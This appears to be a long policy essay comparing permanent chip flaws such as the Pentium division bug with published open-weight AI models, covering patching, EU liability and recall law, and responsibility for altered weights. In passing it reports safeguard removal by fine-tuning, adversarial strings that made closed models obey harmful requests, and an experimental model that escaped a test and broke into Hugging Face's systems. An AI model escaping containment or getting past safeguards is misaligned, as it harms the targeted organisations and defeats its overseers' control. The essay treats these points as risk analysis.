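A model can describe a virus, but building one requires physical material, and people usually get a particular stretch of DNA by ordering it from a company. If the company compares each order with known dangerous sequences, it can refuse a suspicious one, whatever software the customer used. These checks don't stop people who can make the DNA themselves or who buy from a company that doesn't check. The second gap is a good reason to make the checks compulsory.

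Better biological models could make screening less effective. Maiwald and colleagues warn that specialised models might help someone design new hazardous pathogens, and comparing a design with known sequences could miss one that resembles none of them. Tse and colleagues give no figures on how often screening succeeds now, so their framework can't be used to judge whether it is keeping up with these models.

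For hacking, the equivalent protection is to fix the flaws that a model could find. In late September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the argument. But nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so anyone who shares the worry can only make the targets harder to attack.

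There is good evidence that AI can help find flaws, but much less that fixes arrive in time. Z.ai's count of the flaws its models had found does not show how many were fixed, or how many users installed the fixes. Installation may well be the slowest part, as it was with Abbott's pacemaker update. Some devices, such as an old Medtronic insulin pump or an iPhone 11, will never get a fix.

Early access for defenders, the first step of a staged release, helps most when the defenders are large organisations with security staff. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program is less likely to get early access and may not have time to act on the results.

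Tse and colleagues don't measure whether defences are improving faster than attacks, but the gap between open and hosted models gives a rough indication. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind a leading hosted model at hacking, so defenders using the hosted model had about that long to find a flaw, write a fix and get it installed before an attacker could search for the same flaw with an open model. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 suggest this lead has since disappeared for finding known flaws, but not for turning them into working attacks.

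Four months may be enough for a web browser that updates itself, and Cisco took two months to release its protection against the Tegra flaw. But four months is far too short for equipment that someone has to service in person.

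## Who is responsible when a product cannot be updated

In December 1994 Intel offered a free replacement to anyone who owned a Pentium processor with a mistake in its division circuit. No update could correct the mistake. Intel had argued for six weeks that most owners did not need a new chip, but it gave in under pressure from customers and computer makers. A company in the same position today would also face laws on updates, reporting and compensation, several of which are only now taking effect in the European Union. Legislators wrote most of these laws with devices and ordinary software in mind, and some fit published model weights better than others.

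### One wrong division

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found the mistake while studying twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. He was adding up their reciprocals on several computers and comparing the totals. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, recounts that on 4 October 1994 the results from a Pentium and an older Intel 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He spent two and a half weeks ruling out his software, the main circuit board and the data bus, and ran his last test on a display model in an office supply shop.

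The engineer Tim Coe later found a simpler example:

| | 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.333820449 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739069 |

When a flawed Pentium divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, its answer is too small by about 0.006 per cent. Multiplying that answer by 3,145,727 and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should give zero, but the flawed Pentium gets 256. Nicely knew of no single division with a larger relative error.

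The Pentium divided faster than the 486 because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at a time instead of one. At each step it used the leading digits of the two numbers to look up the next part of the answer, a value from −2 to 2, in a table of 2,048 entries. A value that was slightly too high did no harm, because the next one could be negative and correct it. But five entries held a 0 where there should have been a 2, and the chip could not recover from that error.

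Intel blamed a script that had dropped the five entries while transferring the table to the chip's design. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. The missing entries lay along a miscalculated boundary, so he thinks the program that generated the table contained a mathematical error. This seems more likely than a copying error, which would not be expected to follow the boundary. Intel fixed the table by putting a 2 in every unused entry. This filled the gaps and simplified the table, so the circuit needed 74 rows instead of 112.

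Only about one in 9 billion random divisions reached a missing entry, so a test of a billion would have had roughly a one in ten chance of finding the flaw.

### Intel decides who needs a new chip

Intel's engineers had found the flaw by about May 1994. Like Nintendo in 2018, the company began correcting new units without telling the public. After Nicely reported the flaw to Intel on 24 October and had no useful answer for six days, he emailed about a dozen writers and publications. A trade newspaper ran the story on 7 November. Many customers were furious to learn that Intel had known since the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*.

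At first Intel replaced a chip only if the owner could show that their work needed the accuracy. It estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, which implies that the user does about 900 divisions a day. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers and estimated that spreadsheet users could meet an error as often as once every 24 days. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. IBM made a competing processor, and Shirriff thinks IBM's analysis was contrived to use numbers that triggered the error. Nicely's view was closer to Intel's.

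Intel was probably right about the risk, but its policy was still bad. Owners had paid for a processor that could divide correctly, and they could check in a spreadsheet that theirs sometimes didn't. The policy made them justify their request for a replacement to Intel, which had made the mistake and would have to pay for the new processor. Replacing a processor, unlike replacing a pacemaker, puts nobody in danger, so Intel could have let owners decide.

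On 20 December, Intel offered to replace the flawed Pentiums, and its chief executive, Andrew Grove, apologised to customers who had found the company "arrogant and uncaring". Intel also paid for installation, as MicroDesign Resources' *Intel Relents on Pentium Bug* (1995) reported. Hewlett-Packard had set a precedent for a simple offer with its first HP-35 calculators, from 1972, which made several mathematical errors. Harrison (2006), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, mentions that the company had already sold 25,000 of them when it told users about the problem and offered a replacement.

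### How few owners accepted

An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times expected about four million owners, including every corporate buyer, to ask for a new chip, but far fewer did. Four months after the offer, the Wall Street Journal article *Computers* (Hill, 1995) put the total at about half a million, or less than 10 per cent of the flawed computers in use. Companies were returning chips from about a quarter of their machines, while only 1 to 3 per cent of consumers asked for replacements. These are estimates from computer makers and retailers, because Intel would not release its own figures.

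Inconvenience explains part of the difference. Intel and the computer makers sent technicians to companies with ten or more similar machines, but most consumers had to fit the chip themselves or take the computer to a service centre. Even with a free chip, finding and fixing the affected machines would cost a company between $31 and $289 per computer, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times. Owners also had no deadline for replacing the chip, since Intel (1999) described the offer as a lifetime replacement policy.

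Intel took a $475 million charge before tax to replace chips and write off stock, according to its 1994 annual report. Hill attributed about half of that to 1.5 million flawed chips that Intel had not yet sold. He concluded that the company could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars by making the offer immediately. That is plausible only if an early offer would have kept customers calm enough to continue buying the flawed chips.

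So Intel met its responsibility to owners, and most of the flawed chips stayed in use. That was acceptable for this flaw. Programmers had also found a workaround. They multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before a risky division, which leaves the answer unchanged but makes the chip look up different entries in the table. Most programs ran only about 1 per cent slower with the workaround.

Had the flaw been a security flaw, Intel's estimate of 27,000 years would not have applied, because it assumed that numbers reached the chip more or less at random, and an attacker picks the input that causes the failure. An attacker could have triggered a one-in-9-billion flaw as easily as any other, and a remedy that nine in ten owners ignored would have left most of them exposed.

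### Proofs and correctable processors

The Pentium's longest number format allows 2¹⁶⁰ pairs of numbers. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need more than 10³¹ years to try them all. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) write that formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at Intel since the 1994 flaw.

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel expanded its use of formal proof to check chip designs. Engineers first proved the Pentium Pro's arithmetic correct as a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, proof became part of ordinary product development. For the Core i7, Intel replaced most testing with proof for the entire part of the chip that carries out calculations, which handles more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. The work took about 20 person-years, and the team was about as large as one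 that relied on testing.

Three mistakes in that part still reached the first sample chips, the fewest for any major part of the processor. One was in a case the specification had left open, and another was in logic that engineers had not finished proving. The third was an error in the protocol between two parts of the chip, which the verified part followed correctly. Intel caught all three before it sold any chips, because it spends 9 to 12 months testing samples. This testing is valuable because real chips run much faster than simulated ones. All the earlier simulation on a large group of servers amounted to a few minutes of running time on one finished chip.

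Intel also made its processors correctable. A processor carries out complicated instructions by following microcode, a set of small internal steps. The Pentium stored its microcode in read-only memory. The Pentium Pro, released in 1995, had space for up to 60 replacement steps, which the computer could load each time it started. Intel had added this feature to help engineers find faults during development. After the division flaw, Shirriff writes, Intel realised it could also use the feature to fix chips it had already sold. Later Intel processors have received microcode corrections for problems including Spectre, a security flaw made public in 2018.

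Nobody had ordered Intel to do any of this. A $475 million charge was reason enough, because Intel's customers could see the mistake and buy from a competitor. Customers have less influence when they can't see a flaw or when it harms someone else, and several recent laws deal with such cases.

| Law | What it covers | Main date |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Applications to sell connected medical devices | 29 March 2023 |
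| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Digital products on the EU market, whatever their age | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the EU market from this date | 9 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Products placed on the EU market from this date | 11 December 2027 |

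### Updates for medical devices

Section 524B, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to companies that ask the FDA for permission to sell a connected device. A company must submit a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after sale, including flaws that outsiders report. It must make updates available on a regular schedule it can justify for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components, which should make it easier to tell which products contain a component later found to be flawed.

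The law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. In its guidance, the FDA treats a device with Bluetooth or another radio link as able to connect to the internet, so a maker would find it hard to get approval today for a pump like the ones Medtronic recalled in 2019.

The section does not cover those old pumps. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the requirements do not apply to applications submitted before 29 March 2023. An older device comes under them only if its maker changes it in a way that needs a new review. Congress preserved the FDA's existing powers over the security of older devices, but the FDA can't use them to add an update mechanism to a pump built without one.

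The duty also requires only making updates available. Abbott would have met it in 2017, but about three-quarters of its devices still had the old firmware two years later.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers far more products, including phones, consoles, chips and commercial software. It leaves out medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

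The Act's design requirements depend on the maker's assessment of the risks. Where they apply, a product must reach the market without known exploitable flaws, and its maker must be able to fix later flaws through security updates. These updates should install automatically unless the user opts out. A boot ROM cannot meet the update requirement. But the Act lets a maker explain in its technical documents why a requirement does not apply to a product, so it does not appear to ban code fixed in silicon.

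The rule on known flaws may matter more. In 2019 Apple released an iPad with the checkm8 flaw, which it had already corrected in software. In 2025 Raspberry Pi put a chip on general sale after contestants had shown how to break its security. From 11 December 2027, a maker that did either would have to argue that nobody could exploit the flaw under practical conditions. That argument would be reasonable for an attack that needs an ion beam but poor for one that needs a cable.

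Article 13 of the European Union (2024) text requires the maker to deal with flaws for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the date support ends when they buy. The European Commission can set a longer minimum for kinds of product where makers' support periods prove inadequate.

Five years may be too short for flaws of this kind. The first iPhone with the checkm8 flaw was eight years old when the flaw became public, the first phones with the A12 were almost eight when usbliter8 appeared, and the Xbox One was twelve when Gaasedelen broke its security. The Act calls for a longer period for products that people normally use for longer, so the period depends largely on how honestly makers estimate a product's lifetime.

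If a maker learns during the support period that a product does not meet the requirements, it must immediately correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it, as appropriate. National authorities can order the same measures, and fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A permanent flaw cannot be corrected, and withdrawal only helps people who have not yet bought the product, so the remaining options are a recall or a compensating control. "As appropriate" gives authorities some discretion, and it seems very unlikely that one would recall hundreds of millions of phones over an attack that requires physical access to the phone.

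### Reporting a flaw that has no fix

The reporting rules already apply. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, explain that a maker must report severe security incidents and any flaw in its products that it knows attackers are actively exploiting. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a website described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The maker must give an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available. The maker must also tell affected users.

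The duty to report covers old products, even though most of the Act will never apply to them. Commission guidance published in July 2026 confirms that the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Makers do not have to search their old products for flaws, but they must report a flaw once they know that attackers are using it.

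This is probably the most useful part of the Act for permanent flaws, because a warning is often all that a maker can offer. But publishing an exploit, as Paradigm Shift did, does not trigger the duty without reliable evidence that someone has used it maliciously. The duty also applies only to the maker. If Magnet's account is true, it knew about Apple's flaw for well over a year, and the Act would not have required it to tell anyone.

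A central collection of reports about unfixable flaws would also be valuable to a thief. The European Commission notes that in exceptional circumstances, a national team may delay a report for security reasons before passing it to its counterparts in other countries.

### Who pays for the harm

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although a court may presume some of this when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

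The directive replaces a 1985 law and explicitly counts software as a product. Its introductory text includes AI systems in this category. The directive does not settle whether a file of weights is software without a program to run it. A court could also treat the weights as a component of the finished system, and makers of defective components can be liable too.

Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from missing software updates that were needed to keep the product safe, provided that supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. If a phone was safe when new but became dangerous because its maker stopped sending security updates, the maker could be liable for a resulting injury. It would not be liable if it had offered the update and the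 owner had not installed it. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but the risk of liability gives manufacturers a financial reason to do so.

A permanent flaw is simpler in one respect, because the defect was there from the start. The manufacturer's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that the manufacturer itself did not know is not enough. At least five people or teams found the Switch flaw within about a year of the console's launch, so this defence would probably have failed for Nvidia.

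But most of the flaws in consoles and phones would not support a claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files, so a patient injured through an insecure pacemaker would have a strong case. It does not cover the price of the defective product or breaches of privacy. Someone whose photographs a thief copied from an old iPhone would have to rely on other laws, as would a Pentium owner who lost money because of a spreadsheet error.

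Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts a program online is not liable for it. A company that builds the program into a product it sells is liable for defects in the program.

This exemption will probably do little for the largest developers of open-weight models. Z.ai gives away GLM-5.3's weights and sells subscriptions to the same model, and Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, so a court could easily find that publishing the weights is part of the business. The exemption seems more likely to protect a university group that has nothing to sell.

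### The AI Act's power of recall

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers must give technical documents to the authorities on request and information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer is excused from the first two duties if it publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and pass on the model. GLM-5.3's licence may not qualify, because it requires the largest companies to undergo a security review before hosting the model.

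No such exemption exists for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code recognises how hard it is to monitor an open model after release, and that it emphasises safeguards before release and clear information for users.

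Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and can make any promises from it binding. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

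The Act defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products that people use. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that hosts a model can disable it in minutes, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it switched off two models worldwide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer do any of the three.

### What a recall order could still reach

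An order under Article 93 binds the developer. It could require Z.ai, for example, to remove its own download page, stop hosting the model or publishing further versions in the EU, and write to the business customers it knows about.

Other companies would probably follow. A platform such as Hugging Face would have little reason to keep offering a model that the Commission had publicly called dangerous. Companies that had built the model into their products would also have a legal reason to drop it, because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider any recall when deciding whether a product is defective. National authorities can also order firms to withdraw AI systems that present a risk, which would include some products built on the model. Together these effects would remove the model from most respectable businesses in Europe.

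They would do little about anyone who already had a copy and wanted to keep it. Intel offered owners a better chip for free, and fewer than one in ten took it. Someone using a model to break into computers would have even less reason to give up their copy, since it works and they would get nothing in return.

Counting the recovered copies of a model would also be misleading. Even if a developer could somehow delete 99 per cent of the copies, the holders of the rest could replace the deleted ones within days. By contrast, recovering 99 per cent of Intel's flawed chips would have removed about 99 per cent of the wrong divisions.

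Acting quickly would help, but an evaluation followed by a dialogue would take weeks at least. When gpt-oss-120b had 3 million downloads a month, people and automated systems were downloading it about 100,000 times a day. At that rate, even an order on the second day would come after many people had the file.

The power to restrict a release is therefore more useful than the power to recall one. If a developer hosts a model first and announces that it will publish the weights later, the Commission can ask it to wait before then. Two weeks, the delay for GLM-5.3, is probably too short for an authority to evaluate a new model. Khawam makes the related argument that US export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

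The threat of an order may also influence developers before they publish. A company that expects to lose its European customers if a model turns out to be dangerous has another reason to test the model properly, but this affects only companies that have European customers.

### When someone else has altered the weights

The hardest question is who should be held responsible for the harm if a developer publishes a model with safeguards, someone removes them, and someone else uses the altered copy in an attack.

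One reason to hold the developer responsible is that it knows, when it publishes weights, that people will remove the safeguards. They have done so with thousands of open models, sometimes for less than $200. The developer is also the only party that could have tested the model beforehand or decided not to publish it. The person who altered the model may be anonymous, and the attacker may be in another country or have no money. If neither can be made to pay, the victim bears the loss from a decision that benefited the developer.

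Özcan and colleagues support this side with two points. First, well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and ordinary tests may not reveal the change, so the developer can't blame every failure on a criminal. Second, licences are a weak protection. People allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

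On the other side, the law does not usually make the seller of a general-purpose tool pay for a crime that someone else commits with it. The developer of an open model cannot see the misuse, stop it or correct the copy. Its liability would have no natural end, since people may find new ways to train the same weights for decades. Large companies might buy insurance or stop publishing weights, and universities and small firms would probably stop. The public would then depend on a few hosted models, and defenders would lose tools such as the open model that Hugging Face used to investigate its breach.

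A victim would also struggle to prove that publishing a particular model caused the harm if the attacker could have used any of several similar ones. The same marginal-risk argument that supported Inkling's release would be a defence in court. Each developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another developer's model, and the victim might recover nothing.

Current EU law only partly settles who is responsible. Under the new Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's responsibility for it. This covers a company that sells a fine-tuned model, but not a stranger who posts an altered copy for free. If the altered copy harmed someone, the original developer could argue that its own version was not defective. The victim could reply that a safeguard so easy to remove was itself a defect,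 and the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party also contributed to the damage. No court has yet decided between these arguments under the directive.

The directive may also discourage thorough risk assessment. Where no more specific rules apply, a modification that changes what a product does counts as substantial only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that carefully studied what fine-tuning could do might therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to whoever did the fine-tuning.

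The AI Act assigns responsibility differently. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. So someone who makes a model dangerous this way usually has no duties as a provider, and the original developer's duties apply to the model it released.

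In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set a clearer rule for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither their models nor any derivatives caused catastrophic harm. If someone else fine-tuned a copy, the original developer would have stayed responsible for it unless the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million, in which case whoever paid for it would have been responsible. Opponents argued that this would discourage open releases, and the governor vetoed the bill.

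The bill's basic idea was sound, although any spending threshold is arbitrary and will cover more powerful changes as training becomes cheaper. A developer can reasonably be held responsible for changes it should have expected and could have tried itself. It is much less responsible for the results of a large training project that someone else designed and paid for. Under such a rule, OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss would be good evidence of care, whatever attackers later managed to do. A developer that had only measured how often its model refused harmful requests would have weaker evidence.

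Courts would have to judge a developer by what a competent one would have found, as the Product Liability Directive does with its test of available knowledge. If liability depended on what developers actually knew, they could reduce their risk by running fewer tests. Intel infuriated many customers by admitting that it had known about its flaw for months, and a company could wrongly conclude from this that it is safer not to look for flaws.

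Even a well-designed rule of this kind would leave many victims without compensation under the directive, because only individuals can claim it. If someone used an altered model to shut down a factory or a hospital's computers, an injured patient could sue the developer, but the factory and the hospital would have to rely on some other law.

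## Where the comparison between chips and weights holds and fails

Chip makers and developers of open-weight models both have to get a product right before release because they cannot correct it afterwards, but nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of weights with boot ROMs. People who argue about open weights usually compare them with open-source software, and occasionally with locks, drugs or cars.

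### Open-source software and master keys

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, begins with programmers who shared their code in the 1980s, when most companies believed in keeping theirs secret. Software shared this way now supports most of the internet. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories. They expect a similar benefit from open weights, because outsiders can examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

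Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept part of this, since testers worldwide will find problems that a company's own staff miss. But someone who finds a mistake in an open-source program can often work out its cause, write a fix and submit it to the project, which can distribute it to every user. With weights, outsiders see the problem but have to guess its cause. For instance, a model's frequent use of the word "delve" may come from formal Nigerian English in its training data, but nobody can check without the data, which developers don't usually publish.

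Some programmers therefore prefer to compare weights with finished code. A reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) likened weights to machine code, the instructions a processor runs. Others likened them to firmware supplied without its source code, which people can run but cannot rebuild. These comparisons describe what outsiders can read, and are little help in judging whether the maker can correct a mistake.

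Of the published comparisons, door locks come closest to an unfixable chip. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to get to everyone who needs it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically, but publishing a flaw in locks may not help them. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key to all its doors. The only complete remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

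Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that AI misuse is harder to defend against than most software flaws, because it often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

AI developers have borrowed much from computer security. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Such a warning gives the maker time to fix the flaw, but no company could issue a fix for convincing fake text, so OpenAI's delay could achieve less.

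### Where the two are alike

People on both sides of the debate agree that releasing weights is final. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal and firmly supports open weights, calls a release "effectively irreversible" in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has more doubts about open weights, also writes that a developer cannot withdraw weights after releasing them. In a later article, *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma add that a flaw in a published model can be copied indefinitely, and that the developer has no practical way to warn everyone who uses it.

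Chips have one advantage over weights, because factories make them gradually. Raspberry Pi and Nintendo could both correct the flaw in units they had not yet made, so later buyers got sound products. A developer that discovers a problem a week after publishing its weights cannot do this, because the published weights are already complete.

Outsiders also keep searching after the maker has stopped. The Xbox One lasted twelve years before anyone publicly broke its boot ROM. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) notes that people sometimes discover new abilities in a model many months after its release. An attacker studying a chip looks for a mistake that is already there, but someone with a model's weights can also train the model to do things it could not do before. The model's developer therefore has to predict what others could add as well as find what is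 already present.

Releasing a corrected version leaves old copies unchanged, and some people will prefer the old copies. Seger and colleagues write that even with open-source software, the people who build on it fail to install fixes more often than not. A software update usually protects the user and takes nothing away, but a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do, such as producing nude images, which gives users a reason to refuse it. Some console buyers similarly looked for early Switch units that still had the hardware flaw.

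### Copies that do not wear out

The harm from a flawed chip declines as the devices containing it go out of use. Suppose owners lose, break or replace half of the remaining devices every three years. After ten years, about 10 per cent would still be in use (0.5^(10/3)). At this rate the average device stays in use for about 4.3 years (3 ÷ ln 2), so the total time during which the flaw can hurt someone is limited, even if nobody ever fixes it.

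A file of model weights doesn't wear out. People may well stop using an old model as quickly as they replace their phones, which reduces the harm from ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice, because fewer people encounter them. But an attacker needs only one copy, and anyone who has kept the file can put it online again. Even if only 10 per cent of the original copies remain after ten years, an attacker can get the model as easily as on the first day.

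Released weights may become easier to use over time. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that the processors to run it could be rented for about $4 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to run released models, including those that now need a room full of equipment.

In nearly all the device cases, the attacker had to hold the victim's device or stand near it. Someone attacking with an open-weight model needs no such access, because they use their own copy, and the victim may never have heard of the model. Victims also lose a common remedy, which was to replace the flawed device. A worried iPhone owner could buy a phone with a newer chip, and most insulin pump users could switch to another pump, but a hospital that refuses to use open-weight models gains no protection from people who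 use them to attack hospitals.

The largest technical difference is that anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can change them, whereas nobody can change a chip's boot ROM. That permanence prevents the chip maker from fixing a mistake in the ROM, but it also prevents attackers from altering the code. An attacker who takes over an iPhone with checkm8 has to start again when the phone restarts, because the original code is still there. A developer that publishes weights can't correct other people's copies either, but it gets no such protection because the people who hold those copies can modify them.

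### What users can repair and inspect

The freedom to alter a model also helps people who want to make it safer. A pacemaker patient has to wait for the manufacturer to write new firmware, while a company running an open-weight model can add a filter or retrain the model without asking anyone. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* uses vLLM-Hook, an add-on library for developers, to illustrate this extra control. IBM signed the open letter, so it is an interested party, but the advantage is real, and owners of flawed chips have nothing like it.

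Repairs to a model's weights are rather imprecise. A user can delete a document with harmful content that a model consults, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights without affecting anything else, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. A programmer who adds a missing length check to a boot ROM can explain exactly what has changed, while someone who retrains a model has to test it again to find out.

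Inspecting model weights has a similar limit. The Xbox One's boot ROM was hard to get at, but people could understand the code once they had it. Released weights are easy to obtain but very hard to understand. Outsiders can quickly discover that a model does something bad, but they can't confirm by reading the weights that it does nothing else bad.

Attackers can learn from inspection too. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of open models to generate strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Apple had a comparable problem when it fixed a flaw in a loader that anyone could study, and the fix led axi0mX to the same flaw in the boot ROM. Publishing weights can thus put other products at risk, including those whose makers kept their own weights private.

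Amodei disputes the letter's broader claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus while defenders would need years to prepare. His company sells closed models, but Shevlane and Dafoe made much the same point about viruses that have no vaccine before that business existed.

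### Whether old models stop mattering

An old model might still matter less as better ones appear. Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If an AI system is likely to escape human control, and the closed models are under control, people would have those six months to prepare with the closed models' help.

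Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has made a stronger version of the argument. He imagined a minor lab publishing a model in 2028 that was as good as the best models of early 2027. He thought much more powerful systems would by then probably detect any terrorist group using the lab's model to build a biological weapon, though he said he was not confident.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), which quotes this exchange, objects that the plan seems to require worldwide surveillance of people who run open models. Few leaders in AI advocate that, and no country could set it up alone in a few months. The objection is persuasive. Kokotajlo's argument also depends on closed models being far ahead, and a lead of six to twelve months may not be long enough to build the defences he has in mind.

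An old model can become less important without anyone becoming safer, for example if attackers abandon it for a newer open model that is better at hacking. The danger from the old model falls only when defenders remove the weaknesses it could exploit.

Software updates can remove flaws that a model could exploit. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026). Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw and a user has updated the browser, an old model can no longer exploit it there. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will have no permanent advantage, and lists standard cloud-hosted web applications among the systems that are easy to patch.

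A few unpatched systems are enough for an attacker who doesn't care which one they break into. Suppose nine in ten systems have the fix and the attacker tries 50 at random. The chance that at least one of them lacks the fix is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the attacker targets one particular system, the chance that it lacks the fix is only 10 per cent. Patching therefore protects a well-run target much better than it protects the public. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, written after the release of GLM-5.3-Flash, likewise calls deploying the fixes the hard part that remains.

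Old models can also improve without any change to their weights if they are given a better harness, the software that lets a model use tools and run programs. In July 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said he believed that an open-weight model from 2025 could do the same in most networks with the right harness. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes the remark, an opinion rather than a test result. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss was weak at hacking, but it had only simple tools, so those results do not necessarily conflict with Ptacek's view.

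It is therefore mostly true that a dangerous ability stays dangerous. Better models will make some older models harmless against software that updates itself. They offer much less protection to equipment that nobody updates, and less still in biology, where people cannot patch their own bodies and a defence may take years to develop.

Alexander accepts that criminals may misuse open models, but expects governments to ban the models after the first serious incident. A ban would come too late for models already published. His partial answer is that AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early incident would give a warning while the available models were still fairly weak. That would work if progress were slow and attacks frequent, but he acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare that there might be no attempt between the two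 stages.

### A mistake and a misused ability

The most fundamental difference between a boot ROM flaw and a dangerous model is that the flaw is a mistake. The USB standard limits the length of the Switch's answers, and the boot ROM exceeded that limit. Anyone who compared the code with the standard could see it was wrong, whatever they thought of Nintendo or piracy. Correcting it would not have affected normal use, since no legitimate program needed an answer that overwrote the console's memory.

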